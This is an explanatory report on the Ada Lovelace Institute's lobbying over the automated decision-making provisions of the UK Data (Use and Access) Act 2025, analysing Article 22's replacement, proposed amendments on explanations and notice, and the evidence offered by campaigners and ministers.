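# The Ada Lovelace Institute under Gaia Marcus on automated decisions in the UK Data (Use and Access) Bill

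## The Institute, the Bill and the earlier rule on automated decisions

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 is a UK law on how organisations may use and share data. Its section 80 rewrote the rules on automated decision-making (ADM), meaning decisions about people that a computer system makes with no meaningful human involvement. Lenders use automated systems to help decide who gets a loan, and employers use them to sift job applications. When the Act was still a Bill, the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute, argued that section 80, then clause 80, would weaken people's protection against automated decisions. The government replied that the old rules were unclear and held back useful technology.

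### The Institute and its director

The Institute dates from 2018 and says its mission is to make data and AI work for people and society. The Nuffield Foundation funds it, as the University of Southampton noted in *Wendy Hall appointed Chair of the Ada Lovelace Institute* (2020). The foundation, which mainly supports research on education, welfare and justice, also appoints the Institute's chair and director.

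On 2 April 2024 the Ada Lovelace Institute (2024) announced that Gaia Marcus would become its director in June. She followed Francine Bennett, who had run the Institute for some months after Carly Kind left. Marcus had worked on data for charities before becoming head of the National Data Strategy at the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport. She had then held senior data posts at the Office for National Statistics and the department for local government. She has a master's degree in human rights.

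Marcus seems to have published nothing about the Bill under her name alone. Marcus, Chaggar, Coldicutt and colleagues' *Data Use and Access Bill* (2025) is a joint letter to MPs and expresses the views of everyone who signed it. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Policy briefing* (2025), which has no named author, is the main statement of the Institute's own position. Michael Birtwistle, the Institute's associate director for law and policy, had put its case to MPs in person when they were considering an earlier version of the Bill.

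### Article 22 as it stood

The UK GDPR is the general data protection law that Britain kept from EU law after Brexit. It places duties on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data, and gives rights to the data subject, the person the data are about. When a bank uses software to score a loan applicant, the bank is the controller and the applicant is the data subject.

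Article 22 of that law gave data subjects the right not to be subject to a solely automated decision that had a legal or similarly significant effect on them. Stopping someone's welfare benefit has a legal effect, and refusing someone a job has a similarly significant one. Although the article is worded as a right, European regulators and the Institute read it as a ban that bound controllers whether or not anyone complained.

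A controller that wanted to automate a decision therefore had to ask whether a person would take a real part in it. If so, Article 22 did not apply. If not, and the decision was a significant one, the controller needed one of three exceptions:

- Contract: the decision was necessary for entering into or carrying out a contract with the data subject.
- Legal authorisation: another law required or allowed the decision and laid down safeguards.
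- Explicit consent: the data subject had expressly agreed to it.

A controller that relied on an exception still had duties to the data subject. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the data subject could have a human intervene, give their view and contest the decision. Where the controller relied on legal authorisation, the Data Protection Act 2018 required it to tell the data subject about the decision in writing. The data subject then had a month to ask the controller to reconsider the decision or take a new one that was not solely automated.

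Stricter conditions applied to special category data, which the law treats as especially sensitive. *AI Governance, Automated Decision Making and IP* (Analinkumar and McCarron, 2025) gives as examples health, ethnic origin, political beliefs, religious views, and biometric and genetic information that identifies a person. A controller could base a solely automated significant decision on such data only with explicit consent or for reasons of substantial public interest.

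A separate rule for the police, in sections 49 and 50 of the 2018 Act, barred solely automated decisions unless the law required or authorised them. Clause 80 relaxed that rule as well, but the Institute's draft amendments dealt only with the general rule in the UK GDPR.

The Institute cited two cases about gig workers to show what Article 22 could do. Italy's data protection authority found that Deliveroo had acted unlawfully in managing more than 8,000 riders through its Frank platform, which could give or deny them access to work. A Dutch court ruled against the ride-hailing firms Uber and Ola. According to the joint letter, that ruling covered automated dismissals, pay setting and pay docking, and the claimants were British. They had to sue in the Netherlands because the data were controlled there. Both cases arose under the EU's version of the law, from which the UK text derives. Neither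 the Institute nor the letter's signatories cited a British court that had overturned a decision under Article 22, so they offered little evidence of what the rule had achieved in the UK.

Ministers thought the rule worked badly. Opening the Lords debate on the Bill, Baroness Jones of Whitchurch told peers that organisations did not know when they could make solely automated decisions or which safeguards applied. She added that some made "hollow attempts at token human involvement" to get round the rule (Parallel Parliament, *Second Reading*, 2024).

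### The earlier Bill

Clause 80 came largely from the previous Conservative government, which had included a very similar clause in its Data Protection and Digital Information Bill. Birtwistle gave evidence on that Bill to a Commons committee on 10 May 2023. According to Parallel Parliament's copy of the official record, he said the change would turn ADM from "a sort of prohibition with exceptions" into something permitted with some safeguards, except where special category data were involved. He feared that this would lead to greater harm.

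Birtwistle also proposed extending the stricter conditions for special category data to any decision that involved high-risk processing, meaning uses of data likely to put people's rights at serious risk. He thought that the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator, should interpret the Bill's key terms instead of ministers. In 2025 the Institute again proposed giving the ICO this role, but the extension to high-risk processing does not appear among its later amendments.

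That Bill fell when the government called the 2024 general election. Labour won and introduced a replacement that the European Audiovisual Observatory called "essentially a revised version". Labour dropped plans to relax the duties to keep records of data use and assess risks in advance, and to replace data protection officers with "Senior Responsible Individuals". In its *Briefing*, Open Rights Group welcomed the removal of other proposals, including a narrower definition of personal data and a power for ministers to set the regulator's priorities.

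The new Bill kept the ADM clause. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer who followed both Bills closely, judged the new Bill better than its predecessors. But in Parallel Parliament's *All 1 Lord Clement-Jones contributions to the Data (Use and Access) Bill* (2024), he described the ADM provisions as very similar to the old ones, with one exception. The Institute also credited Labour with keeping many existing safeguards. It objected partly because the government had first drafted these provisions before ChatGPT appeared, and AI tools had since spread into recruitment and other areas that have no regulator of their own.

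### From introduction to law

- 23 October 2024: The government introduced the Bill in Parliament, starting in the House of Lords.
- 19 November 2024: Peers debated its general principles at second reading.
- 16 December 2024: The Lords committee debated amendments on ADM. Parallel Parliament's *Data (Use and Access) Bill Debate* (2024) has Lord Knight of Weymouth calling a debate three days earlier, on Lord Clement-Jones's own bill about ADM in the public sector, a rehearsal for this one.
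- 21 and 28 January 2025: The Lords held their report stage, at which the whole House can vote on changes. On the first day peers rejected a Conservative amendment to clause 80 by 112 votes to 79, as UK Parliament's *Data (Use and Access) Bill* (2025) records. It would have tied AI used in ADM to five principles, including fairness and "contestability and redress".
- 4 March 2025: A committee of MPs began work on the Bill.
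- 7 May 2025: The Commons held its report stage.
- 19 June 2025: The Bill received Royal Assent and became an Act.
- 5 February 2026: The new ADM rules came into force.

### What the Institute did, and what others did without it

The Institute briefed peers as well as MPs, but no text of a Lords briefing seems to be publicly available. Its influence shows in the speeches at second reading. Parallel Parliament's *Data (Use and Access) Bill* (2024) records Viscount Colville of Culross thanking the Institute and several other groups for helping him understand the Bill. Lord Clement-Jones credited the Institute with the point that safeguards around ADM exist only in data protection law, so no other law would make up for it if Parliament weakened them. Parallel Parliament's *Data (Use and Access) Bill Debate* (2024) records Lord Davies of Brixton, a Labour peer, citing the Institute's worries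 about research. He also objected that the Bill left individuals to enforce their rights when companies should have to show why automation was permissible. The Institute made both points about ADM in almost the same words in March 2025, which suggests that it had settled its main arguments by November.

At that stage the Institute appears to have wanted clause 80 removed. *Briefing on the Data (Use and Access) Bill* (2025), by the civil liberties group Big Brother Watch, lists the Institute as one of nine organisations that had backed opposition to the clause in the Lords.

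By the time the Bill reached the Commons committee, the Institute was asking for less. Its 15-page briefing for MPs proposed nine amendments that would have kept the new, more permissive rule but attached conditions to it. They covered notice to the data subject, a personalised explanation of the decision, the competence of the human reviewer, and who should define the key terms. The Institute cited a survey of the British public in which 50% of respondents wanted clear procedures for appealing to a human against an AI decision and 54% wanted clear explanations of how AI works. Those figures are stronger evidence for better safeguards than for restoring the ban, because people can want a right of appeal without objecting to automated decisions.

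The joint letter went to the same committee and dealt only with ADM. Its signatories went further than the briefing in places, warning for example that weaker rights could endanger the EU's decision to let personal data flow freely to the UK. Marcus signed as director of the Institute, alongside:

- Jasleen Chaggar of Big Brother Watch
- Rachel Coldicutt of Careful Industries
- Jeni Tennison of Connected by Data
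- Steven Croft, the Bishop of Oxford
- Jen Persson of Defend Digital Me
- Gavin Freeguard, a freelance
- John Puntis of Keep our NHS Public
- James Killock of Open Rights Group
- Caroline Wilson Palow of Privacy International
- Shannon Vallor and Ewa Luger of the University of Edinburgh
- James Farrar of Worker Info Exchange
- the Public Law Project, which signed as an organisation

Vallor was also a Nuffield Foundation appointee to the Institute's oversight board, according to the Edinburgh Futures Institute's *Centre for Technomoral Futures Director is new Ada Lovelace Institute Oversight Board*. Several passages match the Institute's briefing nearly word for word, so its staff probably helped with the drafting.

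Big Brother Watch, Open Rights Group, Privacy International and the Public Law Project signed this letter and two others about clause 80, but the Institute signed neither of the others. In the first, which Open Rights Group (2024) sent to the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, on 6 December 2024, 19 organisations and many individuals asked ministers to re-examine the ADM clauses. They cited the A-level grades that an algorithm assigned in 2020 as an example of decisions that people could challenge under the old law but not under the new one. In the second, EFF's *Law enforcement use of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), dated 2 April 2025, 26 organisations and five academics objected that police could withhold the safeguards on grounds such as public security.

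### The briefing's three concerns

Automated decision-making was the first of three concerns the Institute raised with MPs, and nine of the ten numbered amendments in its briefing would have changed clause 80.

The Institute was also concerned about the reuse of personal data for research. The Bill's definition of scientific research included commercial work that could "reasonably be described as scientific", and the Institute feared that AI companies would use it to justify building products from data scraped off the internet. Peers had added a requirement that such research be in the public interest. The Institute asked MPs to keep it, but the Commons removed it. In the Lords debate that followed, as reported on Westminster Brief, the government's spokesperson said the Bill would not expand what counts as scientific research.

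The Institute's remaining concern was a ministerial power to add "recognised legitimate interests". Under the existing ground of legitimate interests, a controller may use data without consent only if the data subject's interests do not outweigh its own. The new ground drops that balancing test for listed purposes, such as detecting crime or responding to an emergency, and clause 70 let ministers add to the list by regulation. The Institute wanted the whole clause deleted. Baroness Jones had questioned the same power in opposition, and Big Brother Watch reminded MPs that she had seen "no strong reason for needing that extra power". She defended it as the minister in charge of the new Bill in the Lords, and it is now law.

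## From a general ban to general permission

The old Article 22 stopped a controller from making significant decisions solely by automated means unless one of three exceptions applied. Section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* now allows such decisions as long as the controller provides safeguards. A ban remains mainly for decisions that use special category data.

There was little dispute about the direction of the change; the argument was about whether it would leave people worse off. The Institute told MPs that organisations treat a prohibition very differently from a "permission with safeguards". The lawyer Emma Erskine-Fox writes in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* that the ICO describes the new approach as "allow-with-safeguards" in place of "ban-with-exceptions". *UK data reforms unpacked* (2025), a guide for businesses by the law firm Freshfields, presents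 the change as an opportunity to use automated decision-making more.

### What Articles 22A to 22D do

- Article 22A defines the terms. It keeps the old test of a significant decision and makes meaningful human involvement the test of whether a decision is solely automated. Anyone judging whether human involvement was meaningful must consider how far the decision rests on profiling, which means using personal data to assess or predict things about someone.
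- Article 22B keeps a ban on solely automated significant decisions that use any special category data, with two exceptions. One is that the data subject has given explicit consent to the use of all the personal data behind the decision. The other is that there are reasons of substantial public interest and, in addition, either a contract makes the decision necessary or a law requires or authorises it. Article 22B also bars controllers from automating a significant decision if they rely on the new ground of recognised legitimate interests to use the data.
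- Article 22C requires safeguards for every solely automated significant decision. The controller must give the data subject information about the decision and let them comment on it, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome.
- Article 22D lets ministers make regulations on what counts as meaningful human involvement, which effects are similarly significant and what the safeguards must include. Both Houses of Parliament have to approve the regulations.

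Section 80 also relaxes the separate rule for the police, who can withhold the safeguards only if a person reconsiders the decision.

The position for special category data is close to the old one. The big change is that controllers may now automate decisions based on other personal data, which Article 22 used to ban in the same way.

### Where the Institute's summary differs from the Act

The Institute summarised clause 80 for MPs in March 2025. Anyone using that summary as a guide to the law should note four differences from section 80 as enacted:

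- The Institute wrote that the restriction on special category data applied to decisions with an "adverse legal effect". The word "adverse" appears only in the rules for the police. Under the UK GDPR, a decision can be significant even if it favours the data subject.
- The summary gave a contract with the data subject as a sufficient reason for automating a decision that uses special category data. The Act also requires a substantial public interest, so it is stricter than the Institute suggested.
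- The Institute wrote that people could ask for "meaningful human intervention". Article 22C refers only to "human intervention", which is a weaker promise.
- The summary left out the bar on combining ADM with recognised legitimate interests. This is a real limit on a ground that the Institute criticised elsewhere in the same briefing.

### A rejected job applicant under both laws

Suppose an employer's system rejects an applicant based on their CV and postcode, and nobody at the employer looks at the application. This is a solely automated significant decision under both laws.

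Under the old law, the employer needed an exception to use the system. The contract exception covered decisions "necessary for entering into" a contract (Fieldfisher, *Article 22*). An employer with 50,000 applicants might have argued that its staff could not read every CV, but one with 50 would have struggled to make that argument. Explicit consent was also doubtful, because consent must be freely given and applicants may fear losing the job if they refuse. A private employer would rarely have had a law authorising it to automate rejections.

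Under the new law, the employer needs no exception, but it still needs a lawful ground for using the applicant's data. The obvious one is legitimate interests, which requires the employer to weigh its interest in sifting applications quickly against the applicant's interests. The employer also has to put the Article 22C safeguards in place. The applicant then has to ask for a person to look at the decision again, or the rejection stands.

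| | Old Article 22 | Articles 22A to 22D |
|---|---|---|
| May the employer automate the rejection? | Only under one of the three exceptions | Yes, with safeguards |
| What ground does it need for using the data? | A lawful ground, such as legitimate interests, as well as the exception | A lawful ground, such as legitimate interests, but not recognised legitimate interests |
| Who must act first? | The employer, by finding an exception | The employer, by setting up safeguards; the applicant must then ask for a review |
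| What if the CV mentions a disability and the system uses that fact? | The employer needs explicit consent or a substantial public interest | The employer needs explicit consent to the use of all the data, or a substantial public interest plus a contract or law |

Erskine-Fox points out that the new rules are not retroactive. If the system rejected the applicant before 5 February 2026, the old Article 22 still applies.

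### Choice

The Institute told MPs that people would "no longer get to choose" whether to be subject to ADM. This overstates the choice they had, because explicit consent was only one of the three exceptions. A lender could rely on the contract exception if it needed an automated decision to agree a loan, and a public body could rely on a law that authorised the decision. Neither had to ask the person to agree to the automation. The joint letter made the same claim, but its signatories listed the contract and legal exceptions and described what people had as "some degree of control".

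People are no longer protected by the requirement that a controller find an exception before using automated decision-making. As the signatories pointed out, a controller can now decide that automated decision-making is in its legitimate interests and go ahead without consent.

People keep a right to object to uses of their data that rest on legitimate interests. Under Article 21 of the UK GDPR, the controller must then stop unless it can show compelling grounds for continuing. The signatories thought this right would be of little help because individuals would have to prove that their objection prevailed over the controller's interests, but Article 21 puts the burden on the controller. However, an applicant who first hears of the system when the rejection arrives has had no chance to object beforehand.

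### Who has to act

According to the joint letter, lifting the ban would place "all the effort" of preventing unlawful or unfair decisions on the data subject. That is an overstatement, because controllers must set up the safeguards whether or not anyone asks for them, and the regulator can fine a controller that breaches Article 22B or 22C.

The objection is still strong. Under the ban, a complainant had only to show that the decision was automated and significant, and the controller then had to prove that an exception applied. Now the complainant must show that a safeguard was missing or that the controller broke some other rule, such as the one on lawful grounds. That is harder for an outsider to find out than whether a human was involved. But the ban also had to be enforced, and a regulator or court had to act in all the cases that the Institute and the letter's signatories cited.

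### Incentives to assess a system in advance

Under the ban, a controller had good reason to work out, before using a system, whether its decisions would be solely automated, and to record which exception it was using. The signatories of the joint letter expected that, without this incentive, controllers would do no more than set up "some form of the safeguards", and that any failings would emerge only once the system was making decisions about people.

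This is plausible, but neither the Institute nor the other signatories offered evidence of how organisations had behaved under the ban. Baroness Jones complained about token human involvement, which is a different effect of the same incentive, but she gave no examples either when she opened the second reading debate.

Other duties also preserve some of the incentive. The UK GDPR still requires a controller to carry out a data protection impact assessment, a written study of the risks to people, before it uses data in high-risk ways. Kennedys' *The UK DUA Act's Reform Pillars*, a law firm's guide, advises organisations to identify all their significant automated decisions, cover the new articles in their impact assessments and document their procedures for human review. A company that follows this advice will do much of what the ban encouraged, but a less cautious one has less to fear than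 before, since it can no longer break the law simply by automating a decision that no exception covered. To close this gap, the Institute proposed requiring controllers to record the safeguards in an impact assessment before they took any decision.

### Postcodes, accents and emotions

The signatories also warned that controllers could automate decisions based on a person's socioeconomic status, postcode, regional accent or inferred emotions "with only the basic set of safeguards". Lord Clement-Jones made a similar point in the Lords about nationality and sex (Parallel Parliament, *Report (1st Day) (Continued)*, 2025).

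They read the text correctly, because none of these is special category data in itself and so Article 22B does not normally apply. The old law did not list them either, but that mattered less because its general ban covered significant decisions whatever data they used. Since February 2026, an employer has therefore no longer needed an exception to reject people by postcode.

Other laws still apply to such decisions. Lord Clement-Jones recalled Baroness Jones telling peers in committee that the data protection framework already requires organisations to respect the Equality Act. He said this was not enough to prevent algorithmic bias and called for mandatory bias assessments. The Institute's amendments would not have filled this gap, because none of them extended the list of special category data or brought back the ban for other kinds of sensitive decisions.

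### Did the ban work?

The Institute's main evidence for the ban was the two cases about gig workers. In the Deliveroo case, the Italian authority found that the company's system significantly affected riders. Article 22A keeps the idea of a similarly significant effect, so a company running such a system in the UK would probably still have to provide safeguards. According to the Institute, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal's ruling against Uber and Ola also covered the profiling of drivers' performance to allocate work. The Institute took its account of the ruling from Worker Info Exchange, which counted the result as a win for itself and whose director, James Farrar, signed the joint letter.

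A larger case came after the Act was in force. On 8 October 2026, the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* summarised a decision by the Dutch data protection authority. The authority found that Uber's systems had temporarily deactivated drivers' accounts over suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and permanently deactivated some over persistently low ratings. Drivers lost their Uber income while their accounts were inactive. The authority held that Uber had broken the EU's ban on solely automated decisions and had not told drivers enough about these decisions.

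The case began when the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a human rights group, submitted complaints from 171 French drivers to France's regulator, CNIL. The incidents took place between 2018 and 2022, years before the fine. CNIL worked with the Dutch regulator throughout, according to its *Automated decisions*.

Uber has stopped the practices but has appealed, and no court has given a final ruling. It disputes part of the findings and considers the fine disproportionate. According to Euronext's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 966 million automating driver suspensions*, Uber said that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief and that it had never automated permanent deactivations.

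If the fine is upheld on appeal, it will be much better evidence for the Institute's argument than the cases it had in 2025. The Dutch authority could act against the automation itself. Under the new UK law, a regulator with the same facts would have to ask whether Uber had a lawful ground for using the data, told drivers about the decisions and gave them a way to reach a person. If Uber met all three conditions, the automatic deactivations could be lawful.

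The joint letter's other example is weaker. The signatories wrote that the Department for Work and Pensions had used algorithms that "falsely flagged" 200,000 people for fraud, but they did not say whether the flags were solely automated decisions. If an official investigated each flag and then decided what to do, neither Article 22 nor its replacement would apply. If the system took significant decisions alone, it did so while the old rule was in force, which would suggest that the rule had failed to prevent the errors. The example is not good evidence for keeping the ban in either case.

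### The case for the change

Baroness Jones complained that the old article was unclear. She told peers that the Bill set out the safeguards "much more clearly" and that human involvement would have to be meaningful "or else it does not count". She also pointed to the duties on record-keeping and risk assessment that Labour had restored. In her view, the package would allow ADM in more circumstances while keeping public trust. She forecast that the Bill would generate £10 billion over 10 years, but that figure covered all eight parts, and she gave no separate figure for clause 80.

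Under the new rule, the employer in the example no longer has to guess whether a large pile of CVs makes automation "necessary". But it still has to judge what is "similarly significant", a phrase kept from the old article, and what makes human involvement "meaningful". Lord Vallance of Balham, the science minister, accepted that controllers might need further legal certainty in future and gave this as a reason for the powers in Article 22D. The government could have clarified the three exceptions without lifting the ban, so their lack of clarity does not by itself justify the change.

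techUK, the trade association for the UK technology industry, supported clause 80 in a briefing of its own. It argued that most uses of ADM are low-risk, and gave as examples personalised services, faster logins and initial checks on whether someone is eligible for credit. It described the Bill as a "risk-based approach" that would let organisations use ADM more widely in such cases.

Two of those examples, personalising a service and speeding up a login, give the argument little support because they rarely have a legal or similarly significant effect, so Article 22 would not have stopped them. At most, the new law can reassure companies that were unsure what Article 22 covered. Credit checks are a better example, since refusing a loan is a significant decision and many applicants want a quick answer. But Article 22B distinguishes between decisions mainly by whether they use special category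 data, rather than by risk, so a controller may automate a high-risk decision about someone's job on the same terms as a routine credit check.

Baroness Jones also quoted the Information Commissioner as saying that the changes would "significantly improve the ICO's ability to function effectively". That remark was about the regulator's own governance, which is in a different part of the Bill, and is not an endorsement of clause 80.

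### The attempt to remove the clause

On 21 January 2025 Lord Clement-Jones moved Amendment 33, which would have deleted clause 80. He told peers that the clause significantly weakened existing protection. But he had labelled the amendment as probing, meaning that he was using it to obtain assurances, in this case about a code of practice.

Lord Vallance said the government would make regulations requiring the ICO to produce a code of practice on AI and solely automated decisions, and would treat this as an early priority once the Bill became law. The code would include guidance on protecting children. Lord Clement-Jones still called clause 80 "probably the weakest link in the Bill", but he withdrew the amendment, so peers did not vote on removing the clause at that stage.

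In the joint letter sent to MPs after this promise, the signatories replied that they welcomed codes as a way to make the law clearer, but that a code could not give people a choice about ADM or stop ministers from weakening the safeguards. They were right on this point, because a code can explain how a controller should meet its duties under Article 22C but cannot restore a ban that Parliament has repealed.

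### The warning about data from the EU

The joint letter's warning about data from the EU concerned the UK's adequacy decision, the European Commission's finding that UK law protects personal data to a standard essentially equivalent to the EU's. The decision was due for renewal in 2025, and the signatories cited the Northern Ireland Human Rights Commission, which feared that losing it would make it harder for people to use healthcare across the island of Ireland. In the Lords, Lord Clement-Jones proposed that ministers assess the Bill's likely effect on adequacy before the EU's review, while Baroness Jones said ministers were already in talks with the European Commission.

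The UK kept its adequacy status. The European Commission (2025) first extended the existing decisions by six months so it could examine the new Act, then renewed them after finding that UK law still offered essentially equivalent protection. According to eucrim, a European law journal, the renewal runs until 27 December 2031 unless the Commission extends it.

The warning had some basis. UEA Law School reports that the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, listed the changes to ADM among the areas that needed close monitoring. But the Commission knew what section 80 contained when it made its decision, so the UK is unlikely to lose its adequacy status over the section unless the rules change again or work badly in practice.

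### The 2026 call for evidence

The UK Government reopened the subject five months after the new rules came into force. Its *Data regulation in the age of AI and other data‑intensive technologies* (2026) invited evidence between 15 July and 9 September 2026 on whether the law needed more guidance, targeted changes or "more fundamental reform". It asked organisations how they decide what counts as a significant decision, how they involve humans and how well their safeguards work, and asked for individuals' experiences of contesting automated decisions.

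Answers to these questions would help settle the disagreement between the Institute and ministers, since neither side had much evidence in 2025 of how organisations behave. They could also lead to looser rules, because the government asked about regulatory barriers to using AI as well as protection for individuals. Osborne Clarke's *Regulatory Outlook* notes that Keir Starmer's government launched the exercise and that it is unclear whether Andy Burnham's new government will pursue it.

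## Telling people about a decision and explaining it

The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* added Article 22C to the UK GDPR. The article requires a controller that automates a significant decision to inform the data subject about it and let them comment, obtain human intervention and contest the decision. It sets no minimum content for the information and no deadline for giving it. Huq (2026) points out in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs* that these duties do not apply when a person takes a meaningful part in the decision, even if AI strongly influences the outcome.

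The Institute objected that people cannot use the other safeguards without good information. Applicants who do not know that software rejected them have no reason to ask for human intervention, and they cannot point out a mistake if they do not know why they were rejected. Amendments 3 to 7 in the Institute's briefing to MPs would have specified details that Article 22C leaves open.

### Amendment 3: notice before and after

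Amendment 3 would have required the controller to contact the data subject before and after the decision. Each time, the controller would have had to tell them that automated decision-making was involved, how far any human was involved and which safeguards were available.

The UK GDPR's general transparency rules already require controllers to tell people about solely automated significant decisions, normally when they collect the data. Controllers often do this in a paragraph of a privacy notice that few people read. Article 22C adds a duty to give information about decisions the controller has taken, but the Public Law Project, in its evidence to the Commons committee, feared that controllers could satisfy it with "generic information in an obscure online privacy notice".

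The Public Law Project also noted that the Bill repealed section 14 of the Data Protection Act 2018, which required written notice of automated decisions authorised by another law. The new law is less explicit than the old one about notice of those decisions.

The Institute drafted an amendment that was narrower than its aim. It told MPs that organisations must notify people whenever automated tools "are involved in decisions", but it put the duty in Article 22C, which covers only decisions that are solely automated. Under the amendment, a recruiter who properly considered a software ranking before rejecting an applicant would still not have had to notify them.

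The ICO now asks employers for more than the text of Article 22C does. Mondaq's *UK data regulator calls for review of automated recruitment* reports that the ICO looked at a selection of employers and found that they needed to be more transparent. The ICO expects recruiters to tell jobseekers how they use automated decision-making and to explain the right to challenge a decision.

### Amendments 4 and 5: a personalised explanation

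Amendment 4 would have added two things to the information that controllers must give. The first was "meaningful information about the logic involved" in the system, along with the significance and likely consequences for the data subject. The UK GDPR already uses these words in its rules on privacy notices and data access requests, so this addition would mainly have changed when people received the information.

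The second addition was a personalised explanation. The Ada Lovelace Institute told MPs that under existing law people could get only general information about a system, not the reasons for the decision made about them.

That was a narrow reading. On 27 February 2025, days before the Commons committee began work, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on the same wording in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. It held that a woman refused a mobile phone contract after an automated credit check was entitled to know how the system had used her data to reach the result. British courts may take EU rulings made since 2020 into account but do not have to follow them. Amendment 4 would therefore have settled a point that is still open in the UK.

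Amendment 5 defined a personalised explanation in four parts:

- Language: it must be clear, concise and in plain language of the data subject's choice.
- Level: it must be understandable to someone with little technical knowledge.
- Content: it must address how the decision affects the person and identify which of their data probably influenced it. Alternatively, it could give a counterfactual, meaning a change in the data that would have led to a better result.
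- Access: it must be free, convenient to obtain and free of deceptive design.

The first part, "language of the data subject's choice", is ambiguous. It could mean that a controller must translate the explanation into any language the person asks for, which would be a heavy burden for a small employer.

Take the job applicant whom an employer's software rejected on the basis of a CV and postcode. An explanation of the first kind might have read:

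> Our software rejected your application on 3 March, and nobody read it. You scored 54 out of 100, and we interviewed everyone who scored 60 or more. A 14-month gap in your work history and the distance between your postcode and our office lowered your score the most.

The counterfactual kind might have read:

> If your CV had shown two more years of experience, you would have scored 61 and we would have invited you to an interview.

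Both could be accurate accounts of the same decision, but the applicant would learn only from the first that the postcode counted. They could then object that they were about to move, or ask whether the software was using postcodes in a way that disadvantaged an ethnic group. The second is more useful to someone who wants to do better next time.

The amendment let the employer choose which counterfactual to give. Often, any of several differences would have changed the result, so a cautious employer could have picked the one least likely to prompt a complaint. This weakens the amendment as a protection against discrimination, which was one of the Institute's reasons for proposing it. Even the fuller explanation would not reveal how the software had treated other applicants, and a person usually needs that comparison to show discrimination.

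Under the law in force, the employer could try sending a much shorter message, saying that software that scores experience and location rejected the application, and that the applicant may comment, ask for a person to intervene or contest the result. Whether this is enough depends on how broadly a court or the regulator interprets the word "information".

### Can the machine explain itself?

Lord Lucas, a Conservative peer, thought automation made explanations easier to provide. In the committee debate, recorded in Parallel Parliament's *All 2 Grand Committee debates in the Lords on 16th Dec 2024* (2024), he said that his daughter's friends were getting "hundreds of unexplained rejections" for their first jobs. He accepted that employers had no time to write to every applicant, but argued that this excuse did not apply to a machine. He proposed an amendment that would have required automated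 processes to provide explanations to the people affected.

The point about time is a good one, since software can produce 50,000 letters as easily as 50. But Lord Lucas also assumed that any good machine can identify and easily set out the reasons for its decisions. That is true of a simple scoring system, which adds up points for each item, but much less true of systems that learn patterns from data, where even the developer may be unable to trace a result to particular facts. The Institute's wording allowed for this, because it required the controller to identify only the data that had "likely influenced" the decision.

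### Amendments 6 and 7: deadlines and records

Amendment 6 would have given controllers at most one month to act on a request made after a decision. The Institute warned that without it, organisations "could take months or years to respond". This seems exaggerated, because the UK GDPR already had a general one-month limit for acting on data subjects' requests, including those under the old Article 22. Controllers could extend that limit by two months in complex cases. The Public Law Project asked only that Article 22C refer expressly to the existing time limit.

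A month is also too long in some cases. An employer may fill a vacancy within days, and the amendment would not have required the employer to keep the job open while someone reviewed the rejection.

The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* has since added a separate statutory procedure for complaints about how controllers use personal data. Controllers have had to follow it since 19 June 2026, including by acknowledging each complaint within 30 days. An applicant can use it if the employer ignores a request for review, but it does not entitle them to a new decision.

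The first of Amendment 7's two parts would have required the controller to have all the safeguards in place, and to record them in a data protection impact assessment, before it took any decision. The UK GDPR already requires such assessments for extensive automated evaluation of people that leads to significant decisions, and Baroness Jones told peers that an assessment must already describe the safeguards. The requirement would mainly have affected smaller systems and controllers that wrote their assessments late.

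The second part would have made every controller publish how it had implemented the safeguards and how people could use them. Private companies have no such duty today, beyond what they must put in a privacy notice. Lord Clement-Jones had proposed publishing the impact assessments themselves, but Baroness Jones replied that the government did not want "even more rigorous requirements". She gave environmental impacts as an example and did not address publication.

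A policy called the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard requires central government departments and their arm's-length bodies to publish a record of the algorithmic tools they use. Baroness Jones said a team had to commit to publishing a record before it received money for a tool. Compliance was slow. Holmes, the Conservative peer who took up the issue of explanations in the Lords, counted 23 records in December 2024, while the Public Law Project had found 74 areas in which government was using automated decision-making.

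### The evidence for better explanations

The Institute supported Amendment 4 with "independent legal analysis" showing that people received too little information to bring a legal challenge. It had commissioned the analysis from AWO, a data rights firm, but did not name AWO in the briefing or describe how the firm had reached its conclusion.

An analysis of this kind can show that the law leaves a gap, but not how many people the gap has affected. That would require a record of those who tried to challenge a decision and had to give up. Peers offered only anecdotes. Lord Kamall, for example, recalled applying for an account with an online bank, which turned him down two weeks later and told him that by law it did not have to explain why. He did not say whether a person had been involved in the decision.

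The Institute's other evidence was its survey of the British public, which it called nationally representative. It gave MPs no sample size, dates or full question wording. The results support the Institute less directly than they appear to, because 54% of respondents wanted "clear explanations of how AI works", which is closer to the general information that controllers already had to provide than to an explanation of one person's decision.

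The survey also asked people what they wanted without making them choose between, say, a fuller explanation and a quicker answer on a loan. Its figures can't show how many people would read an explanation or act on it. A better test would give realistic rejection letters to two groups, one receiving general letters and the other personalised ones, and compare how many errors each group noticed.

But a legal right can be worthwhile even if most people don't ask for it. Most people never contest a parking fine, but the right to do so matters to those wrongly fined. The survey is fair evidence that many people care about explanations and appeals, but the choice between one month and three, or between reasons and counterfactuals, has to be made on other grounds.

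### Lord Holmes's new clause

Lord Holmes of Richmond had proposed to Parliament that people should get a personalised explanation three months before the Institute's briefing to MPs. At second reading on 19 November 2024, he summed up clause 80 as "It's over to you, pal" and asked how people could assert their rights if they did not know that AI was involved. His new clause appeared in the House of Lords' list of amendments dated 3 December and became Amendment 123A.

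Holmes's clause and the Institute's Amendment 5 describe the explanation in nearly the same words. The passages on technical knowledge, influential data and counterfactuals are almost identical. They differ in these respects:

| | Holmes, December 2024 | The Institute, March 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Which decisions? | Any automated decision | Solely automated significant decisions |
| How must people get it? | Free, quickly and through an accessible interface that is easy to find | Free and conveniently |
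| Must the format comply with equality duties? | Yes | Not mentioned |
| Must it enable a meaningful challenge? | Yes | Not in the text, but the Institute gave this as a purpose |

The Institute's version was better drafted than Holmes's in one important way, because his did not define automated decision-making or limit the right to significant decisions. His clause might therefore have entitled people to a personalised explanation of why a website showed them a particular advert.

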